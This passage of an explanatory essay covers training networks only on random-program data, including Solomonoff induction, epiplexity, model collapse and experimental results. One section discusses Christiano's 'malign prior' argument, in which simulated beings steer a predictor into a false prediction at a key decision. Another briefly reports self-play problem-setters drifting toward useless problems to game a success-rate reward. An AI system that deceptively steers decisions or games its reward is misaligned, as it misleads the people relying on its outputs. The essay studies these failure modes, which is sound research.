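With unlimited data, a fixed penalty of a million bits eventually stops mattering. The penalty may matter more for any system people could build. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that predictors based on different universal machines converge with more data, but that computable approximations to them do not always converge.

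### Testing the assumptions

Grau-Moya and colleagues make two assumptions about the network's capacity and training that they call unrealistic. Given these assumptions, they say, the conclusion follows "tautologically".

No single network can fully satisfy the capacity assumption, though ever larger networks can approach that limit. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of a 1963 proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can compute the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 at every step and print whichever symbol has the lower probability. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol of this sequence. A trained network is a predictor of this kind, so every network has at least one computable sequence on which it never does better than a coin flip.

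Even a short program can generate the sequence that defeats a network. It needs only the code for the training run, perhaps a few thousand lines, and an instruction to print whatever the trained network gives the lowest probability. But it must first repeat the entire training run, including every random program in it. It therefore runs longer than the time limit on those programs and could not have been one of them. A model trained under a time limit should predict poorly mainly on sources that need more computation than the limit allows. One such source would be an opponent in a guessing game who had a copy of the network.

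The guarantee still holds within fixed limits. Bloem shows that a mixture over a restricted class of programs, such as all those that finish in a reasonable time, fits data from any source in the class as well as that source does, up to a constant factor. The mixture takes much more computation than any one program in it. Grau-Moya and colleagues estimate that a network would naively need about s layers to simulate programs for s steps, and enough width to simulate many at once. It may need fewer layers if it finds shortcuts, and it can do more steps in sequence by writing out its intermediate reasoning.

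The assumption about training is easier to accept when compute is unlimited. Ordinary training adjusts the weights a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss, and it may get stuck before reaching the best weights. With unlimited compute, a developer could try every possible setting of the weights, to a given number of decimal places, and keep the best. The developer could even do without the network, because a short program can calculate M_{s,L,n} directly by running every program of up to L bits for s steps.

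At realistic budgets, a low loss is poor evidence that training has found anything like the ideal. In the three-program example, a table with entries such as "after 0, 4/7" and "after 01, 2/3" has the same loss as a network that simulates the programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this objection to claims about current language models. A Solomonoff predictor would compress well, but so can a system that does not weigh programs by their length. The objection does not apply at the limit, because a perfect predictor has to match M on all of the infinitely many sequences. Short of the limit, a network may have learned shortcuts that work for common programs and fail on rare ones.

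The third assumption is that the world is computable. Without some assumption, no predictor is better than any other. For example, if all eight sequences of three binary symbols are equally likely, then 0 and 1 are equally likely to follow 01, and no method can predict the third symbol better than chance. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Bloem answers that the theorem stops applying once we assume that the data come from some mixture of computation and randomness. Sterkenburg replies that this is itself a substantive assumption about nature, and hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

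Even if nature is not computable, the bound on M's log loss still holds against any computable predictor, on any sequence. If a weather service has a forecasting program of ten million bits, M's total loss will exceed that program's by at most about ten million bits, however many forecasts they make. Over a long enough run, M's average loss would therefore be almost no higher than that of any forecasting method people could program. Sterkenburg objects that M is not computable, so it is not one of the methods people could use. That is a good objection to M as a practical method, but it gives no special reason to worry about uncomputable physics. Unless human brains do something no computer can, a predictor close enough to M would predict almost as well as people, or better, even in an uncomputable world.

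### A learner without knowledge

A model at this limit would be extremely good at learning from its input but would know nothing specific to our world. Its training data would include the outputs of worlds like ours, but also those of countless worlds with different physics and languages. Before reading any input, it could not tell which of these worlds it was in.

A model trained only on random programs has to get all its knowledge of our world from its input, in a single sequence. Young argues that Solomonoff induction describes ideal performance when a model is in use but has no counterpart to training on a dataset, because it cannot carry what it learns from one sequence to the next. A model with fixed weights has the same limitation. If a user gives it a chemistry textbook in one session and a chemistry question in another, it cannot use the textbook to answer the question. The user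 could join many documents into one long sequence, but Young notes that this may introduce patterns that none of the documents contains, such as the alphabetical order in which they are arranged.

Young himself proposes keeping a set of weights over universal machines and updating them after each sequence in a dataset. He proves that this gives the same class of predictors as Solomonoff induction. A developer could imitate this method by continuing to train the network on real documents, but not if all the training data must be synthetic.

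### Reasoners inside the programs

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior, another name for M, may be "malign" because some of the programs in it contain reasoning beings who might deliberately steer its predictions.

M penalises programs for length but not for running time, so a short program that simulates a universe for trillions of years keeps its full weight. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many neighbours are on. Xu estimates that the rules, a starting pattern and an instruction about which cell to print might together take about 16 bytes, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe that gives rise to intelligent life. The estimate for the starting pattern is little more than a guess, since nobody knows whether such a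 small pattern could lead to life.

Suppose such a civilisation arises. Its members work out that their physics is a short program, and that somebody in another universe may be using M to make an important decision. They find a feature of their world that a simple program would be likely to print, and they take control of it. They use it to write out exactly the data the decision-maker has already seen, followed by a false prediction at the moment of the decision.

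For this to work, the civilisation's program has to compete with an honest one. An honest program that predicts a camera's recordings has to contain the laws of our physics and the camera's location in the universe, which may take many bits to specify. The civilisation's program has to specify its own physics and a place to read from, but the civilisation's members work out what data to write. They can also save bits by targeting only decisions worth influencing. Xu supposes that they target between one in a million and one in a billion of the possible universal machines, and one decision in a thousand. Together, these restrictions would make their program between a billion and a trillion times more likely relative to the honest one, an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

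Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because the lie follows from what the simulated beings decide to do and doesn't have to be written into the program.

A critic in the discussion under *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the beings can only guess which feature of their world the program prints, however intelligent they are, because nothing they observe depends on it. Christiano replies that an ordinary camera on Earth is an equally arbitrary thing for a program to print, and nobody designed it to be easy to find. The beings can write their message in many places at once, including those a simple program would be most likely to read. This reply seems reasonable because the message only has to be easier to read than the camera, though how much easier it would be is unknown.

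A more serious difficulty is that the beings live inside a computable program and M is uncomputable, so they can't calculate M or simulate anybody who uses it. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* argues that they could at most study people who use some practical approximation. But a practical approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that must first simulate a whole universe is very slow, so the beings couldn't influence the approximation even if they understood it. They could influence M, but they wouldn't understand it well enough to direct that influence. A commenter there replies that manipulation does not require a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government, for example, can guess what will win its trust without simulating the government.

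*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed. Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Without that assumption, its data could as easily have come from the inside of a star, so it is surprising that they come from a decision-maker on an inhabited planet. The hypothesis of a civilisation that targets decision-makers explains the coincidence. According to the post, the civilisation would need, among other things, simple physics, fast evolution, a great deal of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. The post concludes that M is probably not malign in practice.

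Solomonoff's bound limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. A program that prints a false symbol loses all its weight as soon as the true symbol arrives, so the total error from steering must be finite. But one false prediction at the right moment could be enough for the beings' purposes. A limit on running time is better protection. Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped their programs after 1,000 steps, too few for anything to evolve. The danger grows only as developers relax that limit, which they would have to do to approach M. Even then, the danger would be less a reason to doubt the model's intelligence than a reason not to trust its advice on the most important decisions.

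## Whether computation can produce anything new to learn

The programs that generate synthetic data are short, often a few kilobytes, so it is not obvious how a model could learn more from their output than the programs already contain. Two standard results in information theory seem to show that this is impossible.

One is the data processing inequality. Let W be something we would like to know, X some data about it, and Y the result of any calculation on X. Then

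I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a blurred photograph of a number plate leaves two equally likely readings. Sharpening software may turn it into a crisp picture of one of them, but which reading is correct remains a 1-bit question. In synthetic-only training, the generator has no data about our world to start with. Its output therefore has no mutual information with tomorrow's weather or the spelling of a French verb, and further processing cannot add any.

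The other result limits the total amount there is to learn. A program with a 256-bit random seed has at most 2^256 possible outputs, so the entropy of its output is at most 256 bits, even if each output fills a disk. Similarly, if the program is 4 kilobytes long, the Kolmogorov complexity of its output can't be much more than 4 kilobytes plus the length of the seed. Adding fresh coin flips would raise both figures, but coin flips aren't worth learning. Even the ideal predictor for random-program data, within any fixed limits, is a short program, so a network with billions of weights would seem to be learning something that fits in a few kilobytes.

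### Learners with limited time

Both results are correct, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that they are a poor guide to what a model can learn, because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect play in chess from the rules and would gain nothing from watching a game. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from those rules and learned superhuman play. Its weights hold megabytes of information, yet by the classical measures it learned almost nothing. For an observer with limited time, having the rules is very different from having the result of thousands of hours of computation.

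Mathematics is a similar case. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the paper, points out that all of formal mathematics has very low complexity, because a short program can list every theorem. A mathematician who can't wait for the program to reach a particular theorem needs lemmas, techniques and a sense of what to try, which take up far more space than the program.

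Finzi and colleagues define a measure for such learners, which they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Take every program P that gives probabilities to the data X and runs within a time limit T. Then find the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is its expected log loss on the data. The epiplexity of X is the length of the winning program. The loss that remains is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity thus counts the structure that is worth knowing at that time limit, and time-bounded entropy counts whatever still looks random.

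Suppose, for example, that a learner already has the starting rows of a cellular automaton and the data are the later rows. Three programs are available.

| Program | Length | Remaining loss | Total | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| guess every cell | 50 bits | 300,000 bits | 300,050 bits | very fast |
| use a catalogue of common patterns | 20,000 bits | 100,000 bits | 120,000 bits | fast |
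| simulate every step | 500 bits | 0 bits | 500 bits | slow |

For the same automaton, the epiplexity is 500 bits if the time limit allows the simulation. If it doesn't, the catalogue has the lowest total and the epiplexity is 20,000 bits, so the learner with less time has forty times as much to learn.

Computation can also produce apparent information that is useless to a learner. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if such generators exist, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length, while its epiplexity is close to a small constant. A 256-bit seed stretched to a million bits therefore looks like a million bits of noise and contains almost nothing to learn.

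### Estimating epiplexity

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate the length of the best one from its training run. Their simpler method, prequential coding, estimates this length as the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. Suppose a network's loss is 4 bits per byte for the first million bytes of training data and 2 bits per byte for the next nine million. The area is 2 million bits, or about 250 kilobytes. A large area requires a long period of improvement, so the area is small for pure noise, where the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, where it falls at once.

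This area is only a heuristic estimate. A stricter method, requential coding, produces an explicit recipe for rebuilding the network. The network trains on samples from a series of teacher networks, and the recipe records only the bits needed to identify those samples, given what the network already predicts. According to *Requential Coding* (2026), this takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The area method usually gives estimates several times higher, but the two correlated well in Finzi and colleagues' tests.

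### Structure from simple rules

Finzi and colleagues applied the measure to the simplest cellular automata, which are single rows of 0s and 1s. There are only 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. A network received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 makes a repeating pattern, and the network learned it almost immediately. Rule 30 is so chaotic that the network made no progress. With rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three generators have the same length and do the same amount of computation, so neither length nor amount of computation determines how much a model can learn from a generator.

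In another experiment with rule 54, one kind of network had to predict the final row directly, while another could write out the rows in between. With small compute budgets, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose with compute. Finzi and colleagues think it was learning to recognise the shapes that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply, presumably because that network had found the rule itself.

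The objection therefore holds for a model with unlimited compute, but not necessarily for one that somebody could afford to train. The ideal predictor is a short but extremely slow program. An affordable model can't run that program, so it has to learn shortcuts, and there is no obvious limit on how many it may need to predict a short program's output.

Some shortcuts are absent from the generator. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a murder mystery. To predict the name of the culprit, a model has to solve the case, though the novelist could have chosen the culprit first and planted the clues afterwards. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version with sequences of eight symbols, in which a random table gives the chance that each symbol follows another. The generator only has to look up the table. The network saw part of the table and learned both to use that part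 and to estimate the rest from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher than when the table was all visible or all hidden. In a similar test with rule 30, the researchers hid some cells of the starting row, and the compute needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

The order of the data matters too, as in the earlier example of a secret and its hash. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but recovering the moves from the position takes some understanding of how games unfold. Networks given the position first had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After some further training, they did as well as the others on chess puzzles and better at judging which side was ahead.

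The evidence here is mostly experimental, but Finzi and colleagues prove, on a standard assumption in cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This guarantees very little structure, since the logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. They also think there is probably no general rule that limits the epiplexity of a program's output to roughly the program's length, but they have not proved this.

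### Whether the structure is useful elsewhere

A model may extract a great deal of structure from its data that does not help with other tasks, and Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task. Their comparison of natural data gives the measure some support. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games, while over 99 per cent of the information in a set of small images was random detail. This fits the common experience that training on text carries over to other tasks more widely than training on images.

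In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small language model on each of five kinds of text. The epiplexity of the text had a correlation of 0.88 with the model's average score on seven other tasks, though with only five points this is borderline evidence (p = 0.05). A larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 43.3 per cent when its training text was chosen by expected epiplexity, against 42.8 with the best earlier method and 42.2 with no selection.

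They also trained a generator to write data that would raise a learner's epiplexity. Both networks started as copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After fine-tuning on a set of language tasks, the learner scored 76.7, compared with 73.9 for GPT-2 without the extra data. But a learner trained on text from an unchanged copy of GPT-2 scored 76.0, so most of the gain did not depend on the generator's training. Most of the gain also came from one task, on which the original GPT-2's scores varied widely between runs.

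When both networks started from random weights, the method made essentially no difference. This result may not apply to all synthetic-only training, because the generator had to write every symbol itself. A random network has no structure to pass on, and the method gives it no computer on which to make any. The generator in Cowsik and colleagues' experiment also starts from random weights, but it writes programs that a universal machine runs. Even a badly written program can print something that took thousands of steps to compute.

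### Models trained on their own output

A more familiar worry about synthetic data is model collapse, in which models can get worse when they train on the output of earlier models. People often cite experiments on model collapse against synthetic data in general, but these experiments usually use model-written text or images, which fall outside synthetic-only training.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of collapse. Models first lose the rare cases in the original data, and later produce a narrow range of output that barely resembles it. Errors can come from limits on what the network can represent or from imperfect training, but finite samples are enough to cause collapse. Suppose one word in 10,000 is "quince", and each model trains on 10,000 words from the model before it and reproduces their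 frequencies exactly. The chance that a sample contains no "quince" is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 per cent. No later model can then produce the word, and if the process goes on long enough, only one word will be left.

They proved a similar result for bell curves. If each generation fits a curve to samples from the last one, the curve's width shrinks to zero, and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. In their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models made more errors on real articles and generated some kinds of text that the first model would never have produced. When each generation kept a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

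The experiment's results were less dramatic than their reputation suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the models' perplexity on real text rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above that of the first model. They also object that developers do not delete all their data each time they train a new model.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if developers keep the old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, with each model generating a new set of stories for the next. When the new stories replaced the old, the loss on the original kind of story rose with every generation. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell. Image models still got slowly worse when the old data was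 kept, and stopped drawing details such as glasses.

A simple linear model shows why keeping old data helps. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds about the same amount to the squared error, so the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, generation i adds only about 1/i² as much, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. Generating a larger set each time isn't enough if the developer discards the old data, because the additions then shrink only as 1/i and their sum still grows without limit, though very slowly.

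*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse or only delays it. They disagree partly because they define collapse differently; Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. When an image model's error doubled over five generations and then stopped rising, one group said it had collapsed and another said it had not. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulation can keep a model stable but still leave it worse than training on the original data alone would have. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable for bell curves if each generation entirely replaces the last, but finds that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome.

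### Adding a verifier

The other main remedy is a verifier, a person or program that checks each generated example and rejects the bad ones. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) showed that this selection can prevent collapse, and *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites cases where training on a verified subset of synthetic data worked better than training on the full human-written dataset.

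In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model is retrained on synthetic data filtered by an imperfect verifier. In their setup, the verifier accepts any example close enough to its own estimate of the truth. Filtering makes the next model less noisy but pulls it towards the verifier's estimate. The model usually improves at first if the verifier is fairly accurate. Over many rounds it converges on the verifier's estimate, including its errors, and a stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens. They also trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated without the filter, but with it they ended up looking about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

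None of this violates the data processing inequality, because the new information comes from the verifier, which supplies at most 1 bit with each yes or no. Under the strict version of the question, the verifier cannot be a model trained on human data, since it would bring information from that data into training. It can still be a proof checker or the rules of a game, which are short programs and make no errors of judgement. A model trained only on those of its own proofs that a checker had found valid would not drift towards false mathematics.

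A model trained on machine-checked proofs could still drift towards useless mathematics, because a checker can confirm a proof without showing that the theorem was worth proving. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes this failure in systems where one language model sets problems for another. If the reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds, the problem-setter drifts towards artificially complicated problems that teach the solver nothing. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) measured epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with limited compute can extract from data, during this kind of training and found that it fluctuated instead of rising steadily.

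### Why a fixed generator does not drift

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training on a model's own output as a random walk. Each model starts where the last one ended and takes another step in a partly random direction, with nothing to pull it back.

A fixed program generator does correct the model's drift, because the generator's output does not depend on what the model has learned, so the model's mistakes never enter the data. Suppose again that one output in 10,000 is of some rare kind, and that each round of training uses 10,000 fresh samples. The first round still has a 37 per cent chance of missing the rare kind, but the chance that ten rounds in a row miss it is only about 1 in 22,000, and the model can learn it whenever it turns up. The developer can also generate more samples at any time. A very rare environment may still never turn up, but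 that problem doesn't get worse from one round to the next.

Generators that learn are an intermediate case. Cowsik and colleagues' generator changes during training, so it could stop producing some kinds of program. The universal machine would still run every program correctly, so the data could become less varied but not false. A developer could restore the variety by adding randomly drawn programs.

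*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) traces model collapse to two older problems: copies lose some of the original, and the world changes after it is copied. A fixed program generator has neither problem, though it avoids the second only because it was never a copy of our world. By the data processing inequality, no learner can get more information about our world from the generator's output than the generator contains, however much compute the learner has. But information theory does not prevent a model trained only on synthetic data from learning skills that would be useful in our world. Whether it would learn them depends on how much structure random programs share with real data, which only experiments can show.

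## What networks trained on random programs have learned

Researchers have run few experiments on random-program data and similar synthetic data, all of them small by the standards of commercial language models. Bloem's largest network has roughly 430 million parameters, going by its width and depth, and Cowsik and colleagues used networks with fewer than 25 million. The experiments show that networks can learn general methods of inference from computer-generated data, and that some of what they learn helps them predict real text, images and sound. None of the experiments shows a network handling anything close to the range of tasks a person can.

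Grau-Moya and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2024. Each random program had 200 memory cells, could run for up to 1,000 steps, and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes each. One was the transformer, the design behind current language models, which can look back directly at any earlier symbol. The other four were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. The best known of these is the LSTM. Each network went through 500,000 updates, each on a batch of 128 sequences, for a total of about 16 billion symbols.

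### Sources with a known best predictor

Nobody can compute the ideal predictor for random programs, so it is hard to tell how close a network comes to it. Researchers have therefore also trained networks on simpler data sources, for which they can calculate the best possible predictions exactly.

Genewein and colleagues review two early results of this kind. In the first, LSTMs trained on coins with many different biases matched the exact Bayesian predictions for new coins. Their internal states corresponded to the numbers of heads and tails seen so far, which are all that an exact predictor needs to remember. In the second, the coins' biases changed at unannounced moments, so a good predictor had to notice each change and stop relying on the older flips. LSTMs and transformers learned to do this promptly, and their total loss over 256 flips was within a few hundredths of a bit of the exact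 method's.

Grau-Moya and colleagues used a harder source, in which the chance of the next binary symbol depends on a varying number of the symbols just before it. For example, the chance of a 1 after another 1 might always be 90 per cent, while the chance of a 1 after a 0 might also depend on the two symbols before that 0. A predictor has to work out from the sequence both the probabilities and how far back to look. An algorithm called context tree weighting does this optimally by averaging over all the possible rules. The largest transformer matched its performance and made almost the same predictions on individual sequences. The largest LSTM performed almost as well.

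The researchers trained and tested these networks on the same kinds of source, not on random programs. The results therefore support one assumption behind the convergence proof, that ordinary training can find a Bayesian mixture, but only for mixtures much simpler than the one over all programs.

### Predicting the output of random programs

When Grau-Moya and colleagues trained the networks on random programs, larger networks again did better. Every network had a lower loss than an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, which the researchers had calculated from the programs. They took the program behind each sequence, removed useless instructions, and worked out the chance of drawing what was left. If that chance is 2^−40, the bound is 40 bits. The networks never saw the programs, so to get below the bound they must have learned to recognise many of the patterns that programs produce.

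The bound is loose, however, because many different programs can print the same sequence and the ideal predictor adds up all their weights. Suppose that 1,000 programs, each with a weight of 2^−40, print a given sequence. The ideal predictor's loss is then about 30 bits, so a network with a loss of 35 bits would beat the 40-bit bound and still be 5 bits short of the ideal. The result shows that the networks learned something substantial, but does not establish how close they came to Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, describe the gap between today's networks and the ideal as still large.

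The networks' errors also grew with the length of the program that generated the sequence. Even the ideal predictor makes more errors on longer programs, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the networks. The measurements don't separate this unavoidable error from error caused by the networks' own shortcomings. Li and Teng's analysis gives a reason to expect some avoidable error too, since a network can be close to ideal on average and still do badly on programs that rarely come up in training.

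A clearer failure appeared when Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as any in training. The transformers failed, while the LSTMs got worse more gradually. On the source with a known best predictor, context tree weighting handles any length, so the failure there was due to the transformers. Genewein and colleagues think the likely cause is the way a transformer labels each symbol with its position, since training never included positions beyond 256. Better engineering may fix that, but the result shows that a network can match the optimal predictor at every length it was trained on without having learned a method that works at other lengths. Solomonoff's guarantee, which covers endless sequences, doesn't apply to such a network.

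*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* makes a different criticism, that the algorithmic structure in this experiment came from the program generator and the network was trained in the ordinary way. This is a good reason not to conclude that training on any large dataset approximates Solomonoff induction, but it is a weak objection to synthetic-only training, because the generator is meant to supply that structure.

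### New tasks

Tasks chosen by people are a more demanding test of networks trained on random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or doing arithmetic. The input was a series of problems with their answers, and the researchers scored only the predictions of the answers. The transformers gained the most from their training, but even their accuracy improved only slightly. The LSTMs gained more than the transformers on the binary sources described above, for which the researchers retrained the networks with a two-symbol alphabet.

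Two years later, Cowsik and colleagues got much better results on similar tests with a self-play method, in which a second network learns which programs to propose. After enough examples, the resulting models came close to 100 per cent accuracy on three tasks: reversing a string, looking up the value that goes with a key, and keeping track of a stack, a pile from which one can remove only the item added last. They also improved at finding the largest of several numbers, finding the smallest, and adding two numbers. Comparison models trained on programs drawn at random from the same language showed little sign of learning any of the six tasks.

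The model was not trained on the addition task, so its results there give some idea of how such a model learns in context. Each example consists of two bytes and their sum, which wraps around to 0 after 255. With only a few examples, the model copies bytes it has already seen. It then becomes less confident, spreading its probability over many answers. After about four examples it gets the last four binary digits of the sum right, and after about eight it gets the first four right as well.

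Plain random programs seem to do badly because so few of them print anything instructive. Cowsik and colleagues sampled 164 million and searched their outputs for five kinds of number sequence. They found 1,526 arithmetic sequences, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but no geometric, quadratic, cubic or Fibonacci-like ones. The learned generator had produced all of these by round 512 of training, after about half a million new programs in a run. The convergence proof allows unlimited samples, so it holds however rare instructive programs are, but at the scale of these experiments their rarity accounted for most of the difference between a model that could add and one that could not.

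A network can also learn to run a program it is given. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a small transformer on randomly generated programs in MicroPy, a simplified language that can still express any computation. The transformer predicts each small step of a program's execution, using a scheme that keeps long calculations within its limited input. Although its training programs had no particular meaning, it then ran programs that people had written, including binary multiplication and a solver for logical puzzles. Training on random programs can therefore teach a network to run meaningful ones in the same language. But an ordinary computer already runs programs perfectly, and running a given program is easier than inferring an unknown one from its output, which prediction requires.

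### Predicting real data

Bloem asked whether random computation could prepare a model for real data. He generated his data with random LSTMs, which he found worked better than random programs. Each LSTM took a few starting characters and a longer sequence of noise, and produced 512 characters. Bloem stored these outputs and gave some of them to later random LSTMs in place of noise, so that some of the data had passed through several LSTMs, as his theory calls for. He used a new LSTM for every batch, so that a model could not simply learn the patterns of one, and kept adding fresh noise to the store. He trained transformers on about 20 million of these sequences, or roughly 10 billion characters.

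Bloem then tested the transformers, with no further training, on English Wikipedia, a German book and computer code. As a baseline he used a Markov model, which counts what has followed each short run of characters earlier in the same input. If "e" has followed "th" seven times out of ten, the model predicts "e" after "th" with a probability of about 70 per cent. The transformers did substantially better than the baseline. However, Bloem had chosen some training settings using separate portions of these real datasets, so a little information from them influenced the training, as in Cowsik and colleagues' experiments.

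On most of the artificial datasets, however, the transformers did not beat the baseline. In one of these sets, every six random bits are followed by the same six in reverse, so a model that learned the rule would need only half a bit per symbol. Bloem's models didn't solve it, and he comments that a truly universal model should have no problem with such a task. Yet the models did beat the baseline on Wikipedia. They had probably learned patterns common to many kinds of data, such as the tendency of frequent characters to stay frequent, without learning to infer rules in general. Those patterns are useful for compressing text, but learning them falls far short of Solomonoff induction.

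Figures from Cowsik and colleagues help show how much such models learn about real data. The table gives the log loss, in bits per byte, of small models with 1 million parameters. Chance is 8 bits, and each figure comes from averaging the predictions of four models.

| Test data | Plain random programs | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Code in the language C | 7.92 | 4.16 |
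| Small photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Arithmetic sequences | 7.94 | 0.22 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The models trained on plain random programs learned almost nothing that helps with text, code or photographs, and could not even continue an arithmetic sequence. Their apparently good result on DNA is misleading, because the DNA file uses only eight symbols and guessing uniformly among them would give a loss of 3 bits.

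Self-play did far better, but its loss on web text, 5.34, is still high. In the compression tests that Genewein and colleagues review, the ordinary compressor gzip reduced Wikipedia to 48.1 per cent of its size, or about 3.85 bits per byte, when it worked on 2,048 bytes at a time. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but it suggests that the self-play model has learned which characters are common and some of the ways they repeat, but little about English.

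Results from plain random programs may understate what random data can teach a model. Bloem also generated data with Grau-Moya and colleagues' machine, raising its limits on memory, program length and running time by factors of up to 250, but random LSTMs worked better. He suggests two reasons. LSTMs run quickly on graphics processors, so they do more computation in the same time, and the sequences they tend to produce may happen to be more like text. If the second reason is right, the choice of generator provides some of what a model would otherwise have to learn from real data.

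### The effect of scale

All of these results could improve with larger models. Bloem trained transformers of four sizes, and the larger ones predicted real data better. The improvement slowed slightly at the largest sizes, which he thinks may be because all the models could process only 512 characters at a time.

Cowsik and colleagues fitted a formula to their self-play results:

L(C) = E + A × C^−α,

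where L is the loss on some kind of real data, C is the amount of computing power used in training, and E is the level towards which the loss falls. The exponent α determines how fast it falls. For web text α is 0.123, so ten times as much compute removes about a quarter of the loss above E, and halving that part of the loss takes about 280 times as much. Published exponents for models trained directly on text are somewhat lower, between 0.048 and 0.099. On most other kinds of data the exponents were also broadly similar to those from direct training.

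This is the most encouraging result so far for synthetic-only training, because it suggests that a model can improve steadily on real data without training on any. But similar exponents don't mean similar performance. Cowsik and colleagues expect E to be higher for a self-play model, which has no contingent information to draw on. The fitted curves also come from models that are very small by current standards and were trained on at most 34 billion bytes. Models trained on plain random programs improved much more slowly with compute.

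Research on compression suggests that small models may be a poor guide to large ones. Genewein and colleagues review tests in which networks with up to 20 million parameters compressed the kinds of data they had trained on very well, but not other kinds. The more general skill that Chinchilla showed on photographs and speech presumably appears somewhere between 20 million parameters and the billions in large language models, though the training data also differed. Cowsik and colleagues' models are near the bottom of that range and Bloem's largest is inside it, so a much larger model trained on random programs might do things that none of these can. Nobody has yet measured how such a model's abilities depend on the variety of programs it trains on, which Genewein and colleagues list as an open question.

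### Further training on real data

Bloem also tested whether pretraining on random data helps a model learn from real data. He took a medium-sized transformer trained on random data and trained it further on Wikipedia or the Linux source code. It reached a given level of performance about 1 million sequences sooner than a transformer that started from random weights, but both ended up at about the same loss. With faster training they converged on exactly the same loss, although both runs were sometimes unstable. The comparison doesn't count the 20 million random sequences used in pretraining, which far exceed the 1 million saved. Bloem justifies the extra training on the grounds that a single pretrained model could be reused for many later tasks.

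The pretrained model also kept much of its ability on other kinds of data while it learned a new kind. Bloem suggests this could help a model cope with unfamiliar data after fine-tuning, but he leaves measuring how much it helps to future work.

Cowsik and colleagues found a similar head start with their largest self-play model. It needed 320 million bytes of sound recordings to finish learning, while a model that started from random weights needed 496 million. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million bytes. The difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end. In both sets of experiments, the network that started untrained eventually learned from real data most of what the other had learned from synthetic data.

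## What carries over from procedural data to real tasks

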